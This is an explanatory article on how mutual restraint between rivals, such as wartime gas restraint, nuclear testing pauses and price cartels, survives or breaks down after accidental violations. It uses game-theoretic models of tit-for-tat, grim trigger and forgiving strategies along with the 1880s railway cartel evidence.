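# How mutual restraint between rivals survives or collapses after an accidental violation

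## What is mutual restraint, and what makes a violation accidental?

Mutual restraint means that each rival refrains from something it could do, on condition that the other refrains too. Countries at war have kept poison gas in storage on these terms, and nuclear powers have stopped testing bombs. Accidents under such arrangements do not all have the same effect. According to the RAF Museum's *The Battle of Britain Phase Four*, German bombs fell on London by mistake on 24 August 1940, the RAF retaliated by bombing Berlin the next night, and Hitler responded with an all-out attack on British cities. On 2 December 1943, a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari blew up an American ship full of mustard bombs. The gas injured 628 servicemen and merchant sailors, according to the US Military Health System's *Mustard Disaster at Bari* (2015), but neither side took this as a reason to start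 using gas. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro asked why some unintended events of that war led to escalation while governments disregarded others.

### Restraint with and without a treaty

A mutual restraint regime is an arrangement in which rivals each forgo an action on condition that the others do too. This condition matters more than a signed agreement. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) argued that an arms-control agreement is enforced mainly by the expectation that each side will abstain only if the other does. His example was the pause in nuclear testing that the United States and the Soviet Union were then keeping. It had no signed text and gave nobody a right of inspection, but each side would probably have resumed testing if the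 other had. Schelling counted the pause as arms control, acknowledging that it was tentative and conditional but noting that any treaty might be too.

Tacit restraint is maintained by conduct and expectation, without a written agreement. Rivals reach it through tacit bargaining, which Downs and Rocke describe in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* as a state trying to shape another's policy through its own behaviour instead of diplomatic exchanges. They call this bargaining rather than coercion because the outcome needs some voluntary cooperation from both sides. One of their examples is a country at war that leaves its chemical weapons unused, hoping its opponent will do the same. Few real cases are purely tacit or purely formal. Britain and Germany exchanged pledges at the start of the Second World War not to use gas first, yet Schelling thought the restraint that followed was largely tacit.

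A treaty records its terms in words, even if the parties never fully understood each other. Without one, each side has to infer the rule from what the other does, so the rule needs to be simple. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gave the example of gas: "no gas" is a clear rule, without the questions of how much, where and against whom that "some gas" raises. He also ran an informal experiment in which players commanding opposing forces on a map had to choose a dividing line without communicating. About three in five on each side drew it exactly along the river, while the fifteen who avoided the river drew fourteen different lines.

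A bright-line rule, such as a ban on all gas, leaves little room to argue about whether it was broken, but even one stray gas shell breaks it. Schelling thought both sides had reason to be cautious, because once a rule is broken, they can't be sure of finding a new one in time to stop the conflict from widening.

### Two games

Game theorists describe the choice between restraint and breach with two simple games. The numbers below are payoffs, and higher is better.

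| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 5 each |
| One breaks the rule, the other holds back | 5 for the breaker, 0 for the other | 3 for the breaker, 0 for the other |
| Both break the rule | 1 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking the rule, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival also breaks the rule. Both sides therefore break it and get 1, when they could have had 3. The stag hunt is named after a story in Rousseau, in which hunters who stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well, but one who runs off after a rabbit spoils the hunt for the rest. In this game, each side does best by matching its rival, getting 5 instead of 3 if both hold back and 1 instead of 0 if both break the rule. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) ranks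 the four outcomes of each game, and the payoffs in the table follow that order.

Let *p* be the probability that the rival will hold back. In the stag hunt, holding back is worth 5*p* on average and breaking the rule is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one third. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 3*p* and breaking the rule is worth 1 + 4*p*, so breaking it is better however much a player trusts the rival. Repetition can make restraint the better choice, because a breach in one round may lead the rival to stop holding back in later ones.

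In a stag hunt, an accident does lasting harm only through the fear it causes, so a convincing explanation restores both sides' reason for restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, the side that had the accident may have gained from it and would gain again from another. Even a true explanation doesn't remove that temptation. The temptation also makes faked accidents worth worrying about, which they hardly are in a stag hunt, where both sides prefer to cooperate.

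The rivals may not know whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. They can't tell from the fact that they are in an arms race. As Downs and Rocke note, an arms race formally requires only that each side prefer mutual escalation to cutting back alone, which is true in both games (1 beats 0). The two sides may even have different preferences, so that one is in a stag hunt and the other in a prisoner's dilemma. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) models a similar problem. In its game, each player almost certainly most prefers that neither buy new weapons, but will buy them if he expects the other to. There is a small chance that a player wants the weapons whatever the other does, and neither player knows which type the other is.

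Governments can also fail to consider restraint at all. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It did not consider what would happen if neither did.

### Five kinds of violation

An accidental violation is a breach that the breaching side's leaders neither ordered nor wanted. This definition covers several quite different events and excludes a couple that look similar.

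A technical accident is a failure of equipment or procedure while everyone is trying to follow orders. During the Cuban missile crisis, a routine American U-2 flight strayed off course over the Soviet Union. A misjudgement occurs when a subordinate tries to follow the rule but applies it wrongly. In September 1939, a U-boat captain sank the passenger liner *Athenia* against clear instructions and said he had mistaken her for an armed cruiser. An unauthorised act occurs when a subordinate knowingly exceeds his orders. When Polish defenders used mustard gas against German troops at the Jaslo bridge, the Germans assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it. Legro says the assumption was correct but came more from hope than from shrewd analysis.

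An act is harder to classify when leaders ordered it but deny that the rule forbade it. Historians still argue over whether Warsaw and Rotterdam were "defended" cities when the Luftwaffe bombed them, which would have made the raids permissible. The bombing was intended, so it was not an accident, but it was not necessarily deliberate cheating either, because that requires leaders to want a breach and know that it is one. Schelling suspected that the testing pause of his day had probably held, except possibly for the tests that were easiest to disguise.

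The definition includes the word "wanted" because a side can cheat and record its violations as mistakes. In September 1939 a German naval staff paper suggested that the leadership give "silent approval" to sinking darkened ships without warning in waters used only by the British. Under this proposal, captains would have to write in their war diaries that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Admiral Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, later testified that the navy never forwarded such an order.

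A false alarm is a report of a breach when none took place. Legro retells the legend of King Arthur's last battle, in which two suspicious armies were negotiating when a soldier drew his sword to kill a snake. The others saw the sword and started fighting. Game theorists use "noise" for the chance that a move is carried out or seen wrongly, so the term covers both false alarms and accidental violations.

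These categories match fairly well the sources of uncertainty between rivals that Downs, Rocke and Siverson identify in *Arms Races and Cooperation*. Problems of control produce technical accidents, misjudgements and unauthorised acts, and problems of interpretation produce disputes about the rule. Strategic misrepresentation corresponds to cheating, and imperfect intelligence to false alarms.

### What the injured side can infer

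These distinctions are drawn by people on the violating side, or by historians years later from the archives. The side that suffers the breach can see the bombed street or sunken ship, but not the orders behind it. Asking the rival may not help much, because its denial can be sincere but false. Hitler and the head of the German navy were convinced that no U-boat had sunk the *Athenia*, and they learned otherwise only when the U-boat's captain returned from patrol at the end of the month.

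The injured side can only estimate the probability that its rival is cheating. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 10%. Suppose also that, in a given period, a cheat would produce an event like this one half the time, and an honest party would produce one by accident 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 such rivals, 100 would be cheats, and 50 of those would produce the event. The other 900 would be honest, and 45 of those would produce it too. Cheats would therefore account for 50 of the 95 events, so the event raises the probability that the rival is cheating from 10% to about 53%.

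After one incident, the injured side goes from thinking its rival is probably honest to thinking it slightly more likely a cheat than not. The result depends on its initial suspicion. The same incident would raise a 2% suspicion to about 17%, and a 30% suspicion to about 81%. A second incident of the same kind would raise the 53% to about 92%, but only if the two were independent. If one faulty instrument caused both, the second adds very little evidence.

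The probability of cheating also depends on how often honest parties have accidents. If they produce such events 20% of the time instead of 5%, the probability of cheating drops to about 22%. A rival known for tight control therefore gets less benefit of the doubt than a sloppy one. An event that a cheat has disguised as a mistake, as in that naval staff paper, carries less information than it seems to.

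None of these inputs is easy to measure, so prior beliefs can strongly influence the judgment. Legro points to the beliefs of the armed forces, arguing that a service that favours a weapon will treat an incident as proof of enemy intent, while one that dislikes it will accept the incident as an accident whatever the evidence. Prior beliefs can also lead a side to excuse a deliberate attack. Hitler reportedly dismissed British raids on Germany in the spring of 1940 as the work of someone who had lost his head, or of the RAF acting on its own, but the British government had approved the bombing offensive on 15 May.

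How much a 53% suspicion should matter depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. If we assume, crudely, that a cheat will keep breaking the rule and an honest party will keep following it, there is a 47% chance that the rival holds back next time. That is still above the one-third threshold in the stag hunt above, so the injured side should keep to the rule. But if being exploited were a disaster, with a payoff of −10 instead of 0 for holding back alone, the threshold would rise to 11/13, or about 85%. The injured side's 90% confidence before the incident was enough to justify restraint even then, but 47% is not.

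Jervis makes the same argument without the arithmetic. States that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does instead of acting at the first ambiguous sign of menace. The time they have is the response window, which is how long a party has to answer a breach before the breach gives the other side a decisive lead. People with the same facts can disagree about how long it is. In the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country had enough margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviet Union built the bomb first.

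### How an accident ends restraint

In a spiral of retaliation, each side keeps answering the other's last strike, even though both would prefer to return to the old limits. Neither has to act in bad faith for this to happen; each only has to see its own strike as a reply and its rival's as a new violation. An explanation could stop the spiral if it came early enough and the other side believed it.

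A pretext is an accident used to justify an escalation that one side already wanted. Explaining the accident is useless in this case, because the side that escalates may already know that the breach was unintended. Legro finds some evidence that Churchill understood that the London bombs were a mistake and was looking for an excuse to bomb cities. An outside observer can't distinguish a pretext from the first step of a spiral without knowing what the retaliating government had planned before the accident.

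An accident can also show that the rule could not be kept. Bomber crews who miss their targets by twenty miles at night cannot reliably spare a city, whatever their orders. The injured side may then fully accept the apology and still give up on the arrangement, because it expects more accidents. A higher accident rate makes cheating a less likely explanation for a violation, but it also makes the rival's promise less reliable. In the original stag hunt, if honest forces break the rule more than two-thirds of the time, the other side does better to stop holding back, just as it would against a cheat.

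## Why can one mistake undo cooperation that both sides want?

Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma hold back only if a breach today will bring a penalty later. A trigger strategy provides that penalty. A player using one holds back until it sees a breach, then breaks the rule itself, either temporarily or permanently. Game theorists call the permanent version grim trigger.

Suppose both sides use grim trigger, with the payoffs given earlier. A player who always holds back gets 3 in every round, while one who cheats gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round. If *d* is the probability that another round follows, holding back is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total and cheating is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Holding back is at least as good as cheating whenever *d* is one half or more. Economists also use *d* to measure patience, in which case a payoff in the next round counts *d* times as much as the same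 payoff now.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, worked out when the threat of punishment deters cheating between two states in continuous time. A state that cheats gets the higher payoff until its rival detects the breach and responds. With the payoffs used here, the threat works if this delay multiplied by the state's discount rate is no more than about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). A state that discounts the future at 10% a year would therefore keep to the rule even if its rival took almost seven years to detect the breach and respond. This surprisingly lenient result assumes that the rival can still punish after seven years.

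Nobody makes a mistake in these calculations, so nobody ever has to carry out the threat.

### One error between two tit-for-tat players

Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy than grim trigger. A player using it holds back in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. Tit-for-tat won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s. But Glynatsi (2017) points out in *Another side of Tit For Tat* that Axelrod assumed players had perfect information about each other's moves. The table shows what happens if side A makes one mistake in round 2.

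| Round | Side A | Side B | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds back | Holds back | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Breaks the rule by mistake | Holds back | 5, 0 |
| 3 | Holds back, copying B | Breaks the rule, copying A | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Breaks the rule, copying B | Holds back, copying A | 5, 0 |
| 5 | Holds back, copying B | Breaks the rule, copying A | 0, 5 |

The two sides go on taking turns like this until one of them makes another mistake. Each averages 2.5 per round instead of 3.

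The effect of the next mistake depends on who makes it. Suppose it is B's turn to retaliate. If B holds back by accident, both sides have held back in the same round, so each copies the other's restraint and cooperation resumes. If instead A breaks the rule by accident, both have broken it, and they keep copying each other's breach, for a payoff of 1 each. This also lasts until one side holds back by accident. The other side then copies it a round later, and the alternation starts again.

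These steps determine the long-run average payoff. Let *e* be the chance that a given side makes a mistake in a given round, and assume it is small enough to ignore rounds in which both do. Mutual restraint and mutual breach each turn into alternation if either side slips, which has probability 2*e*. Alternation turns into mutual restraint if one side slips and into mutual breach if the other does, each with probability *e*. Over a long run, the players must enter each pattern as often as they leave it, so 2*e* times the share of rounds in mutual restraint equals *e* times the share in alternation. The same equation holds for mutual breach. Alternation therefore takes up half of all rounds, and mutual restraint and mutual breach take up a quarter each. The average payoff is ¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

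*The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that even arbitrarily low levels of noise drastically reduce tit-for-tat's performance. *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors* (Ioannou, 2013) derives the average payoff when two tit-for-tat players meet, which is exactly 2.25 for any error rate above zero. When Glynatsi simulated matches of 500 rounds, two tit-for-tat players scored about the same as a tit-for-tat player facing an opponent who moved at random.

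Making errors rarer postpones the damage. If each side makes an error once in a thousand moves, the first error comes after about 500 rounds on average, so an arrangement that lasts only a few dozen rounds will probably never have one.

The damage comes from the copying, not from temptation, because tit-for-tat leaves neither side a way to let a breach go unanswered. In the stag hunt, where neither player is tempted to defect against a cooperator, two tit-for-tat players would still split their rounds in the same way and would also average 2.25 out of a possible 5.

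### The short life of a permanent threat

Two tit-for-tat players can return to cooperation by chance after an error, but between two grim-trigger players the first error ends restraint for good. If each side has a 1% chance of error in each round, the chance that neither errs is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%. Restraint therefore has a 1.99% chance of ending in any given round, and it lasts 1/0.0199, or about 50 rounds, on average. Half of such pairs would lose it by round 35, and only about 13% would keep it through 100 rounds.

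How long 50 rounds last depends on how often the parties have a chance to slip. They last about four years if a round is a month, but less than two months if forces meet every day. Cooperation also ends sooner when there are more parties. If ten parties each make errors 1% of the time, and any breach releases everyone from restraint, cooperation lasts between ten and eleven rounds on average.

Grim trigger, which ends cooperation permanently after one violation, is the harshest of these threats and so the best at deterring a deliberate breach. Its drawback appears only when errors are possible, because an accidental violation then ends cooperation between parties who never meant to cheat.

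### Whose record shows the accident

The examples so far are errors of execution, in which A meant to hold back but didn't. In an error of perception, A does hold back but B thinks it didn't.

Tit-for-tat players respond to both kinds of error in the same way, because B answers what it saw, but the errors affect the players' beliefs differently. After an error of execution, both sides can agree that A broke the rule in round 2 and B answered in round 3. After an error of perception, B still believes this, but A believes that B broke the rule in round 3 for no reason, so each sincerely thinks the other started it.

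An accident that both sides observe is easier to repair because they agree on who should accept the next retaliation without responding. If A committed the violation, it knows that it caused B's retaliation and can choose not to answer it, which is the idea behind contrite strategies. After an error of perception, neither side knows of any violation of its own. To end the exchange, A would have to overlook what looks like an unprovoked breach, and a rival that cheats deliberately could exploit that leniency.

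A side can also make an error of execution without knowing it. For most of September 1939, Berlin did not know that a German submarine had sunk the British liner *Athenia*, so the British and German governments disagreed about the facts, just as they would have after a false alarm.

Game theorists call monitoring public when all the players see the same signal, even a wrong one, and private when each player gets its own signal and can't be sure what the others saw. Suppose two rivals agree that after any breach, both will break the rule for two rounds as punishment and then return to restraint. If a shared instrument wrongly registers a breach in round 2, both sides break the rule in rounds 3 and 4 and hold back again in round 5.

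Now suppose that only B sees the false report. B punishes in rounds 3 and 4. A thinks B's punishment in round 3 is a new breach and punishes in rounds 4 and 5. B returns to restraint in round 5, sees A breaking the rule, and starts another punishment in round 6. The two sides never again show restraint in the same round, even though both follow the agreed procedure exactly.

Ioannou compared the two kinds of error by simulating evolution. Thirty simple computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma against one another for 200 rounds per match. In each of 500 generations, the twenty with the best scores survived, and mutated copies of successful programs replaced the other ten. Errors of perception reduced the programs' scores more than errors of execution did. Above a certain error rate, the populations ended up always breaking the rule. The programs could not explain themselves to one another,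 so the simulation is better evidence about fixed strategies than about governments.

Errors also weaken the threat of punishment. In Ioannou's calculations, when both kinds of error occur 2% of the time, a player who always tries to break the rule averages 1.21 against tit-for-tat, far less than the 2.25 they would average by playing tit-for-tat too. When both occur 20% of the time, the rule-breaker averages 2.29, slightly more than they would by reciprocating, because the tit-for-tat player so often fails to punish.

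### Price wars that nobody provoked

Rivals can't always preserve cooperation by ignoring anything that could be an accident, as Green and Porter (1984) explain in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. They study a cartel, in which firms practice mutual restraint without a court to enforce the deal. Each firm keeps its output low, and prices high, on condition that the others do too.

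The firms in the model make identical goods. Each knows its own output and the market price, but not the others' output. The price depends on total output and on random changes in demand that nobody observes directly. A low price can therefore mean that a rival secretly produced too much, or just that customers bought less.

The firms agree on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, each produces its restricted share. If the price falls below it, they all go back to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, whatever the price does in the meantime, and then return to restraint. Let *R* be a firm's expected profit per period under restraint, *W* its profit during a price war, and *F* the chance in each normal period that the price falls below the trigger. If firms resume restraint *T* periods after the price drop, and *d* measures patience as before, taking part is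 worth

*W*/(1 − *d*) + (*R* − *W*)/(1 − *d* + (*d* − *d*^*T*)*F*).

The first term is what the firm would earn if it competed forever. The second is the extra value of the cartel, which shrinks as wars become longer or more frequent. A firm that overproduces raises its own *R*, but it also lowers the price, which raises *F*. The cartel holds together if these two effects balance at the agreed output, so that no firm gains by producing a little more.

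A rough calculation with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs shows how long a war may have to be to deter cheating. Suppose an honest week has a 2.5% chance of setting off a war, and a war lasts ten weeks. The firms then earn 3 a week for 80% of the time and 1 a week for the other 20%, an average of 2.6. Compared with this average, each firm loses 1.6 a week during a war, or 16 in all. Cheating for one week gains 2, so it doesn't pay if it raises the chance of war by at least 12.5 percentage points, from 2.5% to 15%. If wars lasted two weeks, cheating would have to raise the chance by more than 50 points to be unprofitable. If they lasted one week, or never happened, cheating would pay even if it were certain to be detected.

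When the terms of their agreement are right, complying is each firm's best choice, so no firm ever cheats. The firms can work this out because they know one another's costs. When the price collapses, they all know that weak demand is the reason, but Green and Porter show that they start a price war anyway. A firm that kept its output low while the others expanded would only lose money. And if they all skipped the price war because no one had cheated, firms would expect no price war after the next collapse either, and overproducing would become profitable.

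In Green and Porter's model, the punishment goes ahead even though nobody suspects anyone of cheating. So even a true explanation that everyone believes may not prevent retaliation, because the injured side may also need to show that it would not accept such explanations indefinitely.

The argument depends on four conditions. The industry has to be stable, so that firms know what to expect of one another. Output has to be the only thing they can vary, so they can't punish a suspect alone. They all have to see the same signal, or they couldn't start and end wars together. And the signal has to be unreliable, because if it revealed each firm's conduct perfectly, nobody would cheat and no war would start. Rivals who can inspect one another, or penalise only the party at fault, have less need for collective punishment.

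Green and Porter's model implies that occasional price wars can help a working cartel survive, whereas economists had usually taken a price war as a sign that a cartel had broken down. Green and Porter suggested that American rail freight in the 1880s was a real example of such a cartel.

### The railway cartel

The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of railways that carried grain from Chicago to the east coast when American law still allowed cartels. In a 2022 lecture at MIT, the economist Glenn Ellison said its organiser, Albert Fink, had people count the cars leaving Chicago. Fink therefore knew how much each railway carried, but not whether it was secretly charging less than the official rate. Green and Porter's model has the same problem of undetected cheating, except that firms see the price but not the quantities.

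Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested the idea on weekly data from 1880 to 1886. He asked whether changes in cost and demand could explain the movements in rates, or whether the railways had switched between colluding and competing. After accounting for the weeks when ships on the Great Lakes competed for the grain, he rejected the hypothesis that no switching took place. According to Ellison, rates averaged about 28 cents per hundred pounds in collusive periods and 16 cents in price wars. At the start of the first war, the rate roughly halved in a week, which is hard to explain by cheaper coal or labour.

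*Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) reproduces these data, which cover 328 weeks. Porter estimated that the cartel colluded in 246 of those weeks. The count is 203 according to reports from the time and 251 according to a separate Senate report from 1893.

Porter's result does not by itself confirm Green and Porter's theory, because a cartel that kept collapsing and re-forming would also produce two price levels. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, therefore looked at what started the price wars. If Green and Porter were right, the wars should last for a while and follow events that looked like cheating.

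The estimates that Ellison gave in the lecture imply that the wars lasted about 14 weeks on average. A week of war had only about a 7% chance of being followed by a return to collusion, while a week of collusion had about a 97% chance of being followed by another. The evidence on what started the wars is much weaker. A war was somewhat more likely after one railway had carried an unusually large share of the grain, or after total demand had been unusually high, but these effects were only marginally significant. They were also too small to deter cheating, because a railway that cheated would have gained more from the extra traffic than it lost through the slightly higher risk of war.

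Ellison offers two explanations for this. Fink may have punished too slowly, which would have given the railways reason to cheat, and Ellison did find suggestive signs of secret price cuts. Or Fink may have responded to something the data measure poorly. It is difficult to tell from only eight to eleven price wars. Ellison concluded in 1994 that the estimates gave "some support" to Green and Porter.

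Mariuzzo and Walsh found a clearer trigger by adding grain prices from Chicago and New York. Instability tended to follow weeks in which New York grain cost more than the futures market had predicted. Unusual market shares made no significant difference. Mariuzzo and Walsh suggest that each railway saw a boom from which it had not profited, and could not tell whether its partners had taken the business. This supports the idea that an outside shock can set off punishment when nobody has broken the rule, though the shock here was a boom rather than the slump in the original model. But if the signs of secret discounts are right, the railways sometimes cheated, which firms in the theory never do. Some of the price wars may therefore have punished real cheating, and it is impossible to tell which ones from the weekly figures.

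Levenstein's *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?* examines the documents of another cartel, which sold bromine between 1885 and 1914. As these models predict, the firms' information and their ability to design punishments both affected how well they colluded.

### Unequal rivals, last rounds and decisive breaches

The calculations above treat the players as equals. A side that gets less from the arrangement has more reason to break it, and Fearon shows that this makes lopsided agreements harder to enforce. For example, mutual restraint might give 4 to one side and 2 to the other, instead of 3 each, with the other payoffs unchanged. Under grim trigger, the favoured side will then hold back if the chance of another round is at least one quarter, but its rival will do so only if the chance is at least three quarters. Fearon adds that a side with more to lose if cooperation fails will accept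 worse terms.

Two tit-for-tat players still average 2.25 in the long run even if only one of them ever makes mistakes, because the other copies them. A side therefore can't protect itself just by being careful. But if its rival's breaches do more damage than its own, the two sides no longer suffer equally.

The games in these models also have no known last round. If both sides know when a prisoner's dilemma will end, neither fears punishment after the final round, so both break the rule in it. That leaves no way to punish a violation in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation can survive if the end is uncertain and another round is likely enough. In a stag hunt it can survive even when the end is known, because holding back is still the best reply to a rival who holds back. A short game also limits the harm from accidents. If each side has a 1%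 chance of error per round, a ten-round arrangement has an 82% chance of finishing without one, so the long-run average of 2.25 is a poor guide to how it will go.

Finally, every round in these games has the same stakes, and a player who suffers a breach can always respond in the next one. If a single breach could give one side a decisive lead, the other might have no later chance to punish it, and even a very patient rival could have reason to strike at the first sign of a breach.

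## Which responses recover from mistakes without inviting cheating?

A run of tit-for-tat retaliation ends only if someone lets a breach go unanswered, but a rival who expects breaches to go unanswered may start cheating. Game theorists have proposed several rules for choosing which breaches to let pass. They are easiest to compare using the earlier example, in which side A commits a breach by mistake in round 2 and neither side makes another mistake. As before, each side gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both commit a breach. If only one commits a breach, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

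### Generous tit-for-tat

A player using generous tit-for-tat holds back whenever its rival held back in the previous round. After a breach, it forgives with a fixed probability *g* and otherwise retaliates. If *g* is one third, B has a one-in-three chance of forgiving A's mistake in round 3, which restores mutual restraint. If B retaliates, A has the same chance of forgiving B in round 4, and so on. On average, two retaliations follow the mistake, and both sides hold back again in round 5.

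How much generosity is safe depends on what a cheat could gain from it. Let *T* be the payoff for breaking the rule alone (5), *R* the payoff for mutual restraint (3), *P* the payoff for mutual breach (1) and *S* the payoff for holding back alone (0). A rival that cheats once and then behaves gains *T* − *R*, or 2. In the next round it risks retaliation with probability 1 − *g*, which would cost it *R* − *S*, or 3. Cheating once therefore brings no profit as long as *g* is at most one third. A rival that cheats in every round averages 1 + 4*g*, which stays at or below 3 as long as *g* is at most one half. The limit on generosity is the smaller of the two:

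*g* = min{1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3.

This limit assumes patient players. If a payoff in the next round counts only *d* times as much as one now, the limit falls to 1 − 2/(3*d*), which is about 26% when *d* is 0.9 and zero when *d* is two thirds.

Molander showed that tit-for-tat copes badly with noise, and that adding some unconditional generosity can fix this without exposing a player to exploitation. If each side errs in 1% of rounds, two generous players average about 2.97 points per round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players.

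Generosity also works after a false alarm, because the forgiving side doesn't need to know who was at fault. It works badly when false alarms persist. If a broken instrument reports a breach in every round, B will retaliate in two rounds out of three until the false reports stop. Governments would also find the rule awkward to use, because a rival sees one decision at a time and can't check that the probability of forgiveness is one third.

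### Contrite tit-for-tat

A player using contrite tit-for-tat keeps track of who broke the rule first. It retaliates against an unprovoked breach but accepts retaliation for its own. After A's mistake in round 2, B retaliates in round 3 while A holds back. Under ordinary tit-for-tat, A would retaliate in round 4, but a contrite A doesn't, because its own mistake provoked B. Both sides therefore hold back from round 4 on. Each has earned 5 over rounds 2 and 3 instead of the 6 it would have earned without the mistake, so neither has profited from it.

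A contrite player still retaliates against every breach it didn't provoke, so a cheat can't breach without being punished. But contrition fails when the offender doesn't know it erred, as with Berlin and the *Athenia*, or after a false alarm. Each side then sees the other's retaliation as unprovoked, and they take turns retaliating as tit-for-tat players would.

Contrition also repairs only the contrite side's mistakes. If A is contrite and B plays ordinary tit-for-tat, a mistake by B still starts alternating retaliation.

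### Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, ignores blame. A player repeats its last move if it earned 5 or 3 and switches if it earned 1 or 0, so it holds back only if both sides made the same move in the previous round. After A's mistake, A has earned 5 and breaks the rule again in round 3, while B has earned 0 and switches to breaking it. Both then earn 1 and return to restraint in round 4. Recovering from a false alarm takes only one round longer.

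When both sides use the win-stay rule, they recover from a single error of either kind, but a cheat can exploit it. Against a rival that never shows restraint, a win-stay player returns to restraint every other round, so the cheat alternately earns 5 and 1. This averages 3 per round, the same as mutual restraint. A single deliberate breach doesn't reduce the cheat's total either, since 5 followed by 1 equals two rounds of 3, and a cheat that values early payoffs more than later ones comes out ahead.

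Win-stay, lose-shift also depends on the rival using it. If A plays it and B plays tit-for-tat, A's mistake starts a repeating three-round cycle in which A breaks the restraint alone, then both break it, then B breaks it alone. Each averages 2 per round, less than the 2.5 they would get if both played tit-for-tat and took turns retaliating.

### Waiting for a second breach

A player using tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two breaches in a row. A's mistake therefore draws no retaliation, and both sides hold back in round 3, but B bears the whole loss. Errors defeat this strategy only if they persist. If a fault makes A commit four breaches in a row, or an instrument falsely reports four in a row, both sides end up in permanent breach.

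The table shows how quickly each rule recovers when both sides use it. The last two columns give the average payoff of a rival that cheats on purpose. The rival would get 3 by holding back.

| Response | Both hold back again | Rival cheats every round | Rival cheats every second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Only after another error | 1 | 2.5 |
| Generous (*g* = 1/3) | Round 5 on average | 2.33 | 3 |
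| Contrite | Round 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Round 4 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Round 3 | 1 | 4 |

Tit-for-two-tats recovers fastest, but a rival can cheat every other round without being punished. Contrition resists cheating best, as long as each side can tell when it has broken the rule.

### Tournaments and simulations

Which rule does best also depends on who else is playing. In a computer tournament with noise, tit-for-tat did rather poorly, while strategies that cooperated more than their partners did well. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared the remedies using tournaments, simulations and theory. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat did even better against players that had adapted, restoring cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation.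 This fits the step-by-step results above, since a rival that never forgives needs the other side to overlook its mistakes, which generous tit-for-tat does and contrite tit-for-tat doesn't.

Wu and Axelrod also found that win-stay, lose-shift was not robust. Two years earlier, in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund had reported that it was unexpectedly successful in simulations where strategies mutated and competed over many generations. The two results need not conflict, because a strategy that works well with copies of itself can succeed once it is common but still do badly against other strategies.

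Noise can be more likely in one direction than the other. Positive noise makes an intended breach look like restraint, and negative noise makes intended restraint look like a breach. Signorino (1996), in *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty*, found that the two have very different effects. Positive noise can get forgiving strategies out of endless breach or out-of-step retaliation, but it also opens them to exploitation. A monitoring system that misses many breaches would create positive noise, with both the benefit and the risk.

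### Setting a tolerance threshold

In practice, rivals would probably count breaches over a year rather than in consecutive rounds. Suppose an honest party commits an average of 0.5 breaches a year, all accidental, a cheat commits an average of 4, and breaches occur independently. The number in a year then follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is *m*, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − e^(−*m*), and the chance of at least three is 1 − e^(−*m*)(1 + *m* + *m*²/2).

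| Punishment begins at | Years in which it hits the honest party | Years in which it hits the cheat |
|---|---|---|
| First breach | 39% | 98% |
| Second breach | 9% | 91% |
| Third breach | 1.4% | 76% |

Rivals who wait for the third breach before punishing almost never punish an honest party, and a cheat still has only about a 6% chance of going two years unpunished. The choice between punishing the first breach and waiting for the third matters most when cheats are rare. If 10 rivals in 100 are cheats, punishing the first breach affects about 35 honest parties and 10 cheats in a year, while waiting for the third affects about one honest party and eight cheats.

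These figures assume that the cheat doesn't adjust to the threshold. A cheat that knows it could stop at two deliberate breaches a year, much as a player facing tit-for-two-tats can cheat in alternate rounds. But if the cheat has accidents as often as an honest party, one that uses its whole allowance will be punished after any accident, which happens in 39% of years. A cheat that stops at one deliberate breach a year will be punished in 9% of years. The threshold therefore roughly limits cheating without preventing it, and it suits only breaches that the injured side can survive twice. An American-Soviet treaty on nuclear tests similarly allowed for one or two slight breaches a year.

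Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, found a related effect in a lenient version of grim trigger, which ends restraint for good only after two consecutive rounds with a breach. Without errors, each player would breach once, because a single breach goes unpunished. Errors make a deliberate breach risky, because an accidental one in the next round could end restraint for good. With one of their sets of payoffs, neither player gains by departing from the strategy if the error rate is between about 3% and 28%.

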